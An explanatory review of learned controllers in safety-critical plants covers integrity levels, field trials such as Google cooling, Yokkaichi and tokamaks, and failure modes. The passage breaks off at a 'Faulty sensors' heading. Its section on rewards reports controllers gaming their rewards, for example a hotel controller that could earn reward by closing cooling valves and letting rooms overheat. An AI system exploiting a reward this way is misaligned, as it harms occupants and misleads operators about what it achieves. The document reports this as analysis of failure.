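# Learned components in safety-critical control systems and the assurance of their rare failures

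## Control loops, safety functions and learned components

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft, railway signals, chemical plants and the refrigeration plants that keep warehouses cold. Engineers have long controlled these systems with fixed rules that one person writes and another can read and check, and that always give the same answer under the same conditions. They now use learned components for some of this work. The behaviour of these components comes from training on data or from trial and error. Learned components often outperform the old rules on average, but average performance is a poor guide to the risk of the rare accidents that a safety-critical system has to avoid, which may happen once in millions of hours.

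No system is perfectly safe. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US expert committee report from the National Academies, defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It considers a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. That level can be very low. At the 2022 accident rate for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

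### The feedback loop

In a feedback loop, a sensor measures a physical quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a target (the setpoint) and calculates a correction, and an actuator, such as a valve, motor or switch, applies it. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop repeats. A cold room with a setpoint of −20 °C needs a thermometer, a controller, and a valve that admits more refrigerant when the room is too warm.

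Control loops are often nested, with one loop supplying the setpoint for another. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, says their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. In a large building, a supervisory program might set the temperature of the chilled water leaving the chiller to 7 °C, while a faster controller inside the chiller holds it there.

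In many plants, a programmable logic controller (PLC) does this faster work. A PLC is a rugged industrial computer that reads its inputs, runs a stored program and sets its outputs many times a second. The program consists of logic, timers, counters, arithmetic and standard correction formulas, and an engineer can follow it line by line.

### Control and protection

Because controllers fail, plants traditionally have a second system that takes no part in normal operation. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes process control, which keeps a plant within its normal operating limits, from protection, which detects the onset of a hazard and brings the plant to a safe state. A safety function is an action that prevents or limits a specific hazard. Some safety functions are trips, which shut equipment down once the plant crosses a limit, for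 example by stopping a compressor when pressure is too high. Others are interlocks, which block a dangerous command before it takes effect.

The protective system traditionally has its own sensors, logic and final devices, such as shutdown valves. The process industries call this a safety instrumented system. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group, gives five reasons for keeping it apart from the control system. The first is that a fault in the control system should not also disable protection. The second is that engineers change control systems far more often than protective ones, and separation lets them do so without reopening the safety case, the structured argument that the plant is acceptably safe. Separation also makes the protective system easier to validate, easier to defend against intruders and cheaper to analyse. In practice,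 the degree of separation ranges from systems that share nothing, not even a supplier, to control and safety code running in the same processor, which makes independence much harder to demonstrate.

Each time the control system lets the plant reach a trip point, it places a demand on the protective system. An accident requires both a demand and a failure of the protective system to respond. If the two systems are independent and demands are rare, the accident rate is roughly the demand rate multiplied by the probability that protection fails on demand. A control system that causes a demand once in ten years, combined with a shutdown system that fails once in a hundred demands, gives about one accident in a thousand years. This calculation is not valid if the systems are not independent. For example, a faulty pressure sensor that feeds both systems can create the demand and also prevent the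 response.

In this calculation, HSE accepts a failure rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour for an ordinary control system, or about one failure in eleven years. Anyone who relies on a lower rate is using the control system as a safety system and has to build and justify it as one.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels (SILs), using two numerical scales. A high-pressure shutdown may sit idle for years, so it is graded by its probability of failure when a demand comes. Functions that act often or all the time are graded by their number of dangerous failures per hour. The dividing line is one demand a year. *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the bands and typical uses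 below. The fourth column converts the upper limit of each hourly band into years of continuous running.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand | Upper hourly limit as one failure in | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 11 years | Process shutdown |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 114 years | Process shutdown |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,140 years | Last line of defence, such as isolating an oil well |
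| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 11,400 years | Railway signalling |

### Random faults and design faults

These bands fit hardware best. Valves stick and contacts corrode at rates that manufacturers can measure over thousands of similar parts. Engineers call such failures random. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but the average rate is fairly stable, and a second valve in the same pipe reduces the risk.

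A design fault, called a "systematic" fault in the standards, is by contrast present from the first day but causes a failure only under particular conditions. It then causes the same failure every time and in every copy, so two computers that run the same faulty program fail together. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020.

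Whether software can have a failure rate at all is disputed. Daniels and Tudor think that most such figures deserve no confidence. The opposing view, which they trace to Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood, accepts that software fails repeatably, but holds that failures in use are still random because nobody knows when the triggering input will arrive. IEC 61508 allows this kind of statistics, but the aviation software standard DO-178C does not. The two positions are closer than they seem, because if a program has a failure rate, that rate depends on both the program and the conditions it meets, and can change suddenly when those conditions do.

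Partly for this reason, a SIL requires more than a calculated failure rate. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that this rate covers mainly hardware, so the standard also prescribes methods for specifying, programming, testing and maintaining a system, and these methods are stricter at higher levels. A function must meet all the hardware, software and systematic requirements for a level before anyone can claim it.

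Almost all faults in a learned component are design faults. The computer running it can break, but a trained neural network does not wear out, and as long as its parameters stay fixed, a wrong answer results from the design. However, the usual defences against design faults rely on a written specification and readable code. For a learned component, the data take the place of the specification, as the National Academies observe, and no data set can contain every combination of inputs. There is also no faulty line of code for a reviewer to find.

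### Kinds of learned component

A perception model turns raw sensor data into a description of the world. Its developers usually train it on labelled examples, such as images with the pedestrians marked. The model may learn to rely on the wrong cue. One model for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. The National Academies compare a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, with safety targets of 10⁻⁹, and judge the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is loose, since the 5% counts mistakes per photograph and most of those mistakes would endanger nobody. Still, a camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour. If each dangerous mistake counted as a separate failure, one per billion pictures would mean 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is too frequent even for SIL 1.

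Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a function from sensor readings to control actions. The training program runs the policy, usually in a simulator at first, and adjusts it to increase a numerical reward, such as energy saved. The finished policy outputs an action but need not predict the action's effects.

Other designs keep the prediction explicit by placing a learned model of the plant inside an optimiser. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) built such a system for large buildings, although they describe it as reinforcement learning in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Every five minutes, their program takes about 50 measurements and generates 100,000 candidate combinations of 12 control settings. For each candidate, a group of neural networks predicts the energy use and 24 quantities that have to stay within limits. The program discards a candidate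 if μ + ασ > u, where μ is the networks' average prediction for one of the 24 quantities, σ is the disagreement among the networks, α is a weight that sets how cautious the program is, and u is the limit. It normally picks the remaining candidate with the best energy score, but sometimes tries a less certain one to gather data. The limits hold if the predictions are right, but Luo and colleagues state that they could not guarantee limits on future measurements.

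Language models are the newest learned components. Developers train them on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, then tune them for particular tasks. Most developers also build some randomness into the output, so the same request can produce different answers. PLC programmers try hard to avoid this kind of variation. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC with partners in several other countries, places predictive models at every level from local controllers to site-wide supervision, and language models mostly on business networks. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

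### Where a learned component can sit

The same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on its role in the control system. In the least risky arrangement, it advises an operator, who decides what to do. The operator provides real but modest protection. HSE assumes that a person responding to an alarm typically fails one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best. A person who reviews good advice all day may do worse at spotting the rare bad piece.

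A learned component can also choose setpoints for conventional controllers to hold, as Luo's system did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that this system returned control to the building's fixed rules when no available action was safe. Engineers can restrict each setpoint to a permitted range, but a permitted value may still be wrong for the day's conditions. If the learned component drives the actuators directly, as a steering network in a vehicle does, its output reaches the machine without passing through a trusted inner loop, and engineers usually have less time to catch a mistake.

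Lastly, the learned component can perform the safety function itself, for example by recognising a person in a robot's path and stopping the robot. Its error is then the dangerous failure, and the SIL band applies directly to the component. A learned component outside the safety function can still affect safety. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, explains that such a component can increase the number of demands on conventional protection, and so raise the chance that the protection fails when it is needed.

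Engineers accept these difficulties because fixed rules have limits too. The best settings for a cooling plant depend on weather, load and the condition of the equipment, and there are too many combinations for anyone to write good rules for them all. A detailed physical model would help, but somebody has to build and maintain one for each building. Luo and colleagues trained a controller on data that building systems already record, and reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites. The case for learned components is stronger in vehicles, because no one has managed to write rules for recognising everything that may appear on a road.

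### An illustrative refrigeration plant

Industrial refrigeration shows both the attraction and the hazard of learned components. Refrigerant absorbs heat from the cold rooms as it boils in evaporators. Compressors raise the pressure of the vapour, condensers release its heat to the outside air as it turns back into liquid, and an expansion valve lowers the pressure again. *Holding the Cold* (Chen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) puts the compressors' share of the energy use at about 70%. A compressor is most efficient at full load, but full load often cools the rooms more than they need, and some of the surplus cold leaks away before it is used. The best load therefore changes from hour to hour. Chen and colleagues could compute a near-optimal policy for a site with two compressors, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of compressors, which is one reason to try learning instead.

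Suppose a learned controller sets the compressor load in a refrigeration plant every five minutes, and a PLC carries out the command. The plant is hypothetical, and its numbers are round. Its condensing pressure, the pressure of the refrigerant in the condensers, must stay below 16 bar. The pressure rises when the compressors deliver vapour faster than the condensers can liquefy it, perhaps on a hot afternoon with a fan out of service. A dangerous failure occurs when the pressure reaches 16 bar, and the rate of such failures must stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of the SIL 3 band.

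At twelve decisions an hour, that target allows less than one dangerous failure per 120 million decisions. A year of continuous operation involves about 105,000 decisions.

If nothing else limits the pressure, the learned controller has to meet the whole target alone. An independent shutdown that stops the compressors a little below 16 bar would let the controller meet a less strict target. If the controller were credited with the lowest demand rate that HSE allows to be claimed for an ordinary control system, one demand per 10⁵ hours, the shutdown would have to fail less than once in 100 demands, which is SIL 2. If the controller instead pushed the pressure to the trip point once a year, the shutdown could fail no more than about once in 1,140 demands, and the plant would need SIL 3 protection.

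## Field trials in buildings and industrial plants

Since 2016, learned components have advised on or controlled real cooling plants, heat pumps, chemical processes and fusion experiments. Most of these trials aimed to save energy or relieve operators of tedious work, and most reported success. They reveal far less about dangerous failures, because most were short and engineers left the existing protection in place.

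### Advice to operators

In 2016, Google started with a learned system that recommended settings for its data centres' cooling plants, and operators decided whether to use them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), a company account, reports that the operators learned some good practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But they also found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether the system could do it without them.

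The German chemicals company Evonik has so far used learned models only to advise plant operators. Engineers at its subsidiary Evonik Oxeno simulated more than a million operating states of a chemical process, then trained models to reproduce the results within a fraction of a second. They chose simulation because a plant's historical data cover only a small part of what can happen to it. The system, called COMPAS, reads current process data and shows a recommended operating point on a dashboard, and the operator decides. It is in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. In November 2026, Evonik reported that the first applications used about 6% less steam per unit of product. These applications include the production of 1-butene, a raw material that takes a lot of energy to separate from similar molecules.

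Part of that saving comes from running with less margin. Operators tend to run such plants well inside the product specification, which uses more energy, and the models find operating points closer to the limit. Here the margin protects product quality, but an optimiser may reduce other margins in the same way. In the illustrative refrigeration plant, an optimiser seeking savings could favour full compressor load and so push the pressure towards 16 bar.

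### Control of setpoints

By 2018, Google's system was controlling the cooling directly. It chose commands using an early version of the method that Luo's system later used, and the data centre's local control system checked them against its own limits. Operators could take over at any time, and the old fixed rules served as the fallback. Gamble and Gao confined the system to a narrow operating range, which they acknowledge reduced the savings. At launch, energy use per unit of cooling was 12% lower than before, and nine months later it was about 30% lower. The baseline was the data centres' past performance, so changes in weather, computing load or equipment may explain some of the improvement.

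Luo and colleagues adapted this approach for commercial buildings and made a much better comparison. They tested it at a university cooling plant and at a plant serving a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At one site, the controller could set the chilled-water temperature between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C), along with flows, pressures and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. A hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run. For three months at each site, the learned controller alternated daily with a rule-based one from the equipment maker Trane. The team discarded the first two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. Trane's rules had also been tuned beforehand, so the savings of 9% and 13% are fairly convincing. Still, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats them as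 two live experiments rather than evidence of broad and lasting use.

Defining the limits took a lot of work because nobody had needed to write them down so exactly before. Together with Trane and the building managers, the team drew up 59 limits on commands and 24 on measured quantities such as water temperature. Some contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action, while others were so tight that Trane's rules violated them too. The software could guarantee that commands stayed within their limits, but it kept measured quantities within theirs only most of the time, about as often as Trane's rules did. That may be good enough for comfort, but a pressure limit needs separate protection if the controller stays within it only most of the time.

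The building's control system checked every command and could change it. If the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, control automatically went back to the rules, and a person had to flip a switch to turn the learned controller back on.

Several details of this trial matter for safety:

- At first, the neural networks ignored the commands when predicting what would happen. Trane's rules had issued nearly the same commands throughout the historical data, so a network could predict well from the state of the plant alone. The average prediction error looked good and concealed the problem. The team found it by changing one command at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as an engineer would expect.
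- One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the thermometer on the main supply pipe. The controller learned to ask for 47 °F when it wanted 45 °F. This worked, but the correction would become an error as soon as a technician recalibrated the thermometer, and would remain one until the networks had learned from new data.
- The team retrained the networks every day. Three months of operation therefore tested a long series of slightly different controllers, not a single one.
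- Savings were smallest in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines had little capacity to spare. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons. In the refrigeration plant, overpressure is most likely on a hot afternoon, so a trial with the same timing would collect the least data where the danger is greatest.

Field tests in houses have been rarer and smaller. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found only 43 days of earlier reinforcement-learning tests in homes. They ran their own controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana, where it could change only the thermostat setpoint of a heat pump. After adjustment for the weather, it used 20.9% less energy (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%) than a constant setpoint, which is an easy baseline to beat.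 The learned controller also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times, so part of the saving came from making them less comfortable. Mulayim and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of controllers in a commercial test building, where failures often came from communication errors between software systems rather than from the control algorithms.

### How far to trust the savings

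*Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers describing 206 field tests of heating and cooling control. Only 23 used reinforcement learning. The rest used model predictive control, which plans ahead with a mathematical model of the building and revises the plan as new measurements arrive. The review is therefore stronger evidence about how researchers run field tests than about learned controllers.

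Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71% of the papers used methods that may give unreliable estimates of savings. They compared average energy savings, weighted by test length, for three choices of method, and removed the less reliable tests after each comparison.

| Choice of method | Houses | Commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Measured baseline | 23% | 17% |
| Simulated baseline | 34% | 23% |
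| Whole building controlled | 23% | 13% |
| Part of a building controlled | 25% | 27% |
| Seven days or longer | 22% | 15% |
| Shorter than seven days | 57% | 41% |

Some of these groups are very small. The last row includes only four short tests in houses and four in commercial buildings. Only the comparison between whole and part control in commercial buildings had a large enough sample to test, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.004).

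Each gap has a plausible cause. A simulated baseline is an estimate of the energy the old controller would have used, and its error is often as large as the 10% to 20% saving under study. Researchers also tune the simulations by hand. Khabbazi and colleagues point out, without accusing anyone of cheating, that researchers are under pressure to publish and that impressive results are easier to publish. In a short winter test, the new controller can use less energy by letting the building cool and drawing on heat stored in the walls, which the old controller has to replace after the test.

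Control of part of a building shifts the cost to the neighbouring rooms. If one room is kept cooler, heat flows into it through the inner walls, and the heating next door works harder. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, derive the size of the error. With one controlled zone, and energy prices that are the same in both zones and change slowly, the overestimate divided by the true saving is

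e = α₁₂ / α₁₀

where α₁₂ is the rate at which heat passes between the controlled zone and its neighbour per degree of temperature difference, and α₁₀ is the same quantity for the controlled zone and the outdoors. In their simulated example, the inner walls pass heat twice as easily as the outer ones, so e = 2 and the true saving is about a third of the apparent one. Over five cold days, the controlled zone seemed to save $1.83, but the whole building saved only $0.62. For a room with no outside wall, α₁₀ is zero and the entire saving is an illusion. Of the 80 papers on commercial buildings in the earlier review, 46 controlled only part of a building, and none of those explicitly corrected for this heat flow.

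Khabbazi and colleagues removed the doubtful tests, leaving 53 of the 206. Energy savings in the remaining tests averaged 22% in houses and 15% in commercial buildings. Luo's savings of 9% and 13% are close to the commercial average, so the benefit of better control seems real, though smaller than in many headlines.

### Control of valves and magnets

The longest-running published case of direct control in a chemical plant is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. Nearly all information about it comes from Yokogawa, which supplied the controller. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from liquids with similar boiling points. Conventional controllers could not hold the liquid level steady and make good use of waste heat when rain or snow suddenly changed the air temperature. Operators therefore set two valves by hand, day and night.

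Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning policy on a simulator of a plant owned at the time by JSR, then checked the policy against past records and live data. At first, operators entered the policy's valve positions themselves. In January 2022 the engineers connected the policy to the valves, and it ran around the clock for 35 days. Yokogawa (2022) reports that all the product met its specification and that people basically only had to watch. The plant's interlocks and emergency shutdown stayed in place, and JSR had prepared a response to a malfunction of the AI system.

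The plant, now owned by ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual operation, counting only the steam used to maintain the column's liquid level.

Yokogawa's later customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports that operators telephoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later came to trust it, and staff now rate its reliability at 100%. The calls point to a weakness of human oversight. If a controller's strange actions often turn out well, operators have no easy way to recognise one that will turn out badly.

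Yokogawa's accounts also differ on whether the control model changed. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model remained usable after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The customer story describes a new version, with better stability, that started in April 2022 after a shutdown. If the model changed then, the first 840 hours and the months that followed tested different controllers, and their hours can't simply be added together.

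Yokogawa has since moved to larger processes. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated reinforcement-learning controllers directly control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, which relays the companies' account, the controllers were trained in a simulator and evaluated before being connected to a control system with the existing safety functions, as at Yokkaichi. The reported savings are 10% to 15% of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% of electric power (Cook, 2025). The companies were still evaluating the installation in detail when they announced it in October 2025. In November 2026, Yokogawa released a version of its standard plant control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM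 R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026).

Fusion research provides a clearer case of a learned component replacing conventional feedback controllers. In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that one neural network had controlled the plasma in the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The network set the voltages of 19 magnet coils 10,000 times a second, work that several conventional controllers normally share. The team trained it in simulation, and a conventional controller started each experiment before the network took over. In 2024, Jaemin Seo and colleagues reported a learned controller on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego that adjusted heating power and plasma shape to avoid an instability that can abruptly end an experiment. Because experiments on these machines last seconds and a loss of control mainly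 threatens the equipment, researchers can tolerate failures that would be unacceptable in a chemical plant.

### Safety functions

None of these trials gave a learned component a safety function. The DIII-D trial came closest because its controller steered the plasma to avoid a damaging event, but the controller was not the machine's final protection against one.

| Trial | What the learned component decided | What it replaced |
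|---|---|---|
| Evonik, COMPAS | Advice only | Nothing |
| Google data centres, 2018 | Cooling-plant settings | Operators acting on advice |
| Luo's two cooling plants | Setpoints and some on/off choices | Supervisory rules |
| House in Indiana | Thermostat setpoint | A constant setpoint |
| Yokkaichi column | Two valve positions | Manual control |
| TCV tokamak | Magnet coil voltages | Conventional feedback controllers |
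| DIII-D tokamak | Heating power and plasma shape | Pre-planned or conventional settings |

Most tests in the wider record also used setpoint control. In 148 of the 206 tests that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed, the new controller only adjusted setpoints. In the other 58, it operated equipment such as valves, dampers or compressors directly, and added to or replaced the manufacturer's control logic.

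A good safety record in such a trial therefore reflects the controller, protection and operators together. To assess the controller itself, an engineer would want to know how often it caused a trip, how often it handed control back and how often a person stepped in. Even with those counts, a typical trial is too short to measure rare failures. If the refrigeration plant's learned controller alternated daily with a conventional one for three months, it would run for about 1,080 hours and make about 13,000 decisions. A controller that pushed the pressure to the trip point once a year on average would complete such a trial without a trip almost nine times in ten, so a trial with no trips would do little to distinguish it from a controller that did so a hundred times less often.

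### What the published record leaves out

Trial sites are not a random sample. Preparation of Luo's buildings included repairing their data and improving the existing controls. Yokogawa's project leader approached JSR's elastomers business because it had a record of adopting new technology. The leader also already knew the business's production engineering manager from a committee on AI reliability in plants. Owners with old sensors, few staff or a sceptical manager are less likely to volunteer, and their plants may well be harder to control.

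The protection around a controller can also remove its worst moments from the results. When Luo's controller broke a limit by too much, the rules took over and had to handle whatever happened next. This is good engineering, but the hours under learned control therefore contain fewer bad situations than the controller would have faced alone. The same applies when a nervous operator switches to manual.

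All 104 papers in the review reported benefits, but only 13 gave any information about the costs or difficulties of installing and maintaining the system. Among the 53 more reliable tests, energy results ranged from a loss of 0.4% to a saving of 60.4%. It seems more likely that some disappointing trials went unpublished than that advanced control almost never makes things worse. Company announcements are probably even more selective, since a supplier has little reason to advertise a plant that soon stopped using its product.

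Missing results distort the evidence on safety much more than the evidence on savings. If a few poor trials go unpublished, a published average saving of 15% might really be 10%, which would still interest many owners. Suppose, however, that ten refrigeration plants like the illustrative one each ran a learned controller for a year, and one of them reached 16 bar. One dangerous failure in 87,600 hours is a rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than a hundred times the target. If that plant's owner did not report it, the other nine could still truthfully report a year without a dangerous failure.

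## Experiments on how learned controllers fail

Researchers can provoke failures by changing the weather, the plant or the sensor readings, or by searching for the inputs that a controller handles worst. Such experiments can show that a kind of failure is possible and how it happens, but they seldom show how often it would happen in service. Most are also run in simulation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had tested a controller in a real building.

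### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a component's training data and the data it receives in use. The National Academies list three causes: training data that miss part of the operating domain (the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work), simulations that differ from reality, and changes in how often each situation occurs.

Gaps in the training data caused two failures in an otherwise successful trial by Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025), in *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model of a student office in Syracuse, New York, trained a controller on that model, and ran the controller in the office for about three months. It reduced the heating and cooling load by about 31% and cut discomfort from 1.04 to 0.07 degree-hours a day. A degree-hour is one degree outside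 the comfort range for one hour.

By then the students had moved out, and heat lamps stood in for their body heat. The lamps gave off less heat than the model predicted, so the controller kept cooling the room when it was not too warm. The team retrained the model and the controller on data from after the change, which covered only about a month of winter. On 11 March, a much warmer day than any in those data, the room rose above its temperature limit and the controller shut the cooling off. Retraining the controller on all the historical data solved the problem. The trial's averages looked excellent, and the team found both failures by examining individual days.

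The mistake left an office room warm. A controller trained over a winter could make a similar mistake in the illustrative refrigeration plant on the first hot afternoon, when the condensing pressure is closest to 16 bar.

### Why low average error sacrifices rare cases

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its average error. If a rare situation makes up a fraction p of the training data, that average is

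L = (1 − p) × L_common + p × L_rare

where L_common and L_rare are the average errors in ordinary and rare situations. A network has limited capacity, so an adjustment that helps with ordinary situations may do harm in rare ones. Training accepts the adjustment whenever L falls.

Suppose that hot afternoons with a failed condenser fan account for 20 of the refrigeration plant's 105,000 decisions in a year. A network predicts the pressure with an average squared error of 1 in ordinary conditions and 100 on those afternoons. The average over the whole year is 1.019, of which the dangerous afternoons contribute only 0.019. An adjustment that cuts the ordinary squared error by 3% and doubles it on the dangerous afternoons lowers the yearly average to 1.008. Training to minimize that average therefore favors the adjustment, even though accuracy matters most on the dangerous afternoons.

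The trade-off also leaves the network vulnerable to a change in the mix of situations. If the owner moved it to a plant with unreliable fans, where such afternoons accounted for 2,000 decisions a year, its average error would rise to almost 5. Engineers can give rare cases more weight or simulate more of them, but only for cases they have thought of.

### Simulation and reality

At a research factory in Darmstadt, a team trained a controller in simulation to run a heating network with two gas-fired generators, a boiler and heat storage. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the factory's rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and three real ones.

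| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

The learned controller did better than the other controller on all three measures in simulation but worse on all three in the factory. Three days is a short test, and the two controllers started from different storage temperatures, so the small difference in cost means little. The temperature shortfall is harder to explain this way. The team had calibrated the simulator against the real plant, and its energy totals over two days were within about 6% of the plant's. However, several calibrated parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, so they may have been compensating for something missing from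 the model.

A controller trained in simulation can work in a real building. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes one that was trained in a simulated house and then ran the heat pump steadily in a real house without further training.

A plant can also change after training. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) reports tests on a fusion machine. In seven experiments, a conventional controller held the plasma's position for a tenth of a second, then a learned one took over for the next tenth. Both were accurate to within millimetres, and the learned controller used less voltage. But the learned controller was clearly less accurate when the plasma current was falling. Its parameters were fixed, and the plasma now behaved differently.

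Ageing changes a plant much more slowly, for example as dirt builds up on a condenser. Lademann and colleagues expect gradual losses of efficiency to require new simulations and retraining, but an experiment on ageing would have to run for years or deliberately wear out the equipment.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An obvious defence is to detect when an input is unlike the training data and hand control to something simpler. Many novelty detectors use the network's own internal description of an input, a list of numbers φ(x). The detector calculates

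s(x) = the smallest distance between φ(x) and φ(xᵢ), over all training examples xᵢ

and raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold.

The weakness is in φ. The National Academies explain that networks learn to represent only what their training task requires, which need not include a quantity that never varied in training. If that quantity changes in use, φ(x) may stay the same, and then so will s(x), however large the change. Suppose every condenser fan in the refrigeration plant ran throughout the training period. The network may then not represent the fans' motor current, and the detector would treat a hot afternoon with a stopped fan as an ordinary hot afternoon. A simple alarm on motor current would catch this, but only if someone thought to install one.

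Engineers can estimate a detector's false alarm rate before deployment because they have plenty of ordinary data. Estimating how often it will miss novel inputs is harder because this requires a representative sample of them, and engineers can only collect or create the kinds they already know about. A detector that catches 99% of those may miss most of the kinds nobody imagined. More varied training data helps, but cannot guarantee that every relevant quantity has varied.

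Running a controller in "shadow", where it issues commands that nobody carries out, can safely reveal some surprises. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Data to Valves* with a learned controller for 104 cooling units in a hotel. The small units that cool individual rooms had always been on in the historical data, but their fans were off 23% of the time in live operation.

### Rewards that leave something out

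The reward engineers write for reinforcement learning may omit something they care about. For heat pumps, the reward usually covers energy cost and comfort but not compressor wear, much of it from repeated starts. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, added a charge of €0.0133 per start, based on a €2,000 compressor rated for 150,000 starts. They trained controllers with two standard algorithms and tested them on a simulated house for 14 cold days.

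One controller cut energy cost by 31% and discomfort by 18% compared with the built-in controller, but started the compressor 4.29 times a day instead of 1.07. Someone comparing only cost and comfort would have preferred it. Ahmed and colleagues did not train a version without the charge, so their experiment does not show how much difference the charge made.

The other controller never restarted the compressor, but this may be only because the simulation counted the compressor as running at anything above 0.1% of capacity. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the stable minimum for a real variable-speed compressor is 10% to 20%. In a second test in milder weather, the controller's average command was 9.8%, so a real compressor would probably have had to switch on and off.

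Ali and colleagues identified a cruder loophole. With a bonus for using less energy than a target, their hotel controller could increase its reward by closing the cooling valve and letting the rooms heat up, so they set the bonus to zero. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a study of industrial compressed air, penalises pressure deviations and frequent switching in its reward. Penalties discourage bad behaviour but do not forbid it, so a controller may still incur one if that saves enough energy.

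### An agent that restarts a live process

The reward can also leave out safety. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to defend an industrial network against hackers. They built a software replica of a small plant with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network data packets. It can do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything.

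The agent loses 10 points for each 30-second step in which an attacker has corrupted a tank's process, and 3 points for resetting a process. The reset penalty is the same whatever the process is doing at the time, although in a real plant an interruption that is harmless at one moment could be dangerous at another. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety.

They also had limited data. They recorded 40,000 periods of traffic over 14 days, but estimated that a full model of how traffic depends on the state of the network would need about 100 million, so they used a simpler model in which traffic depends only on what the attacker is doing. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the best version of the agent also relies on a description of how the attacker behaves.

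Le and Stadler report that the best agent's total costs were close to those of an agent that could see the whole network. They do not report how often the agent restarted a process needlessly or missed an attack. Each agent was tested for 20 episodes of 100 steps against each of three kinds of attacker, or 6,000 decisions in all. An agent that made one needless restart per 10,000 decisions would probably have made none in these tests, but it would make about 105 in a year of use at a plant. Every test also included an attacker, while a real plant is rarely under attack.

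### Faulty sensors

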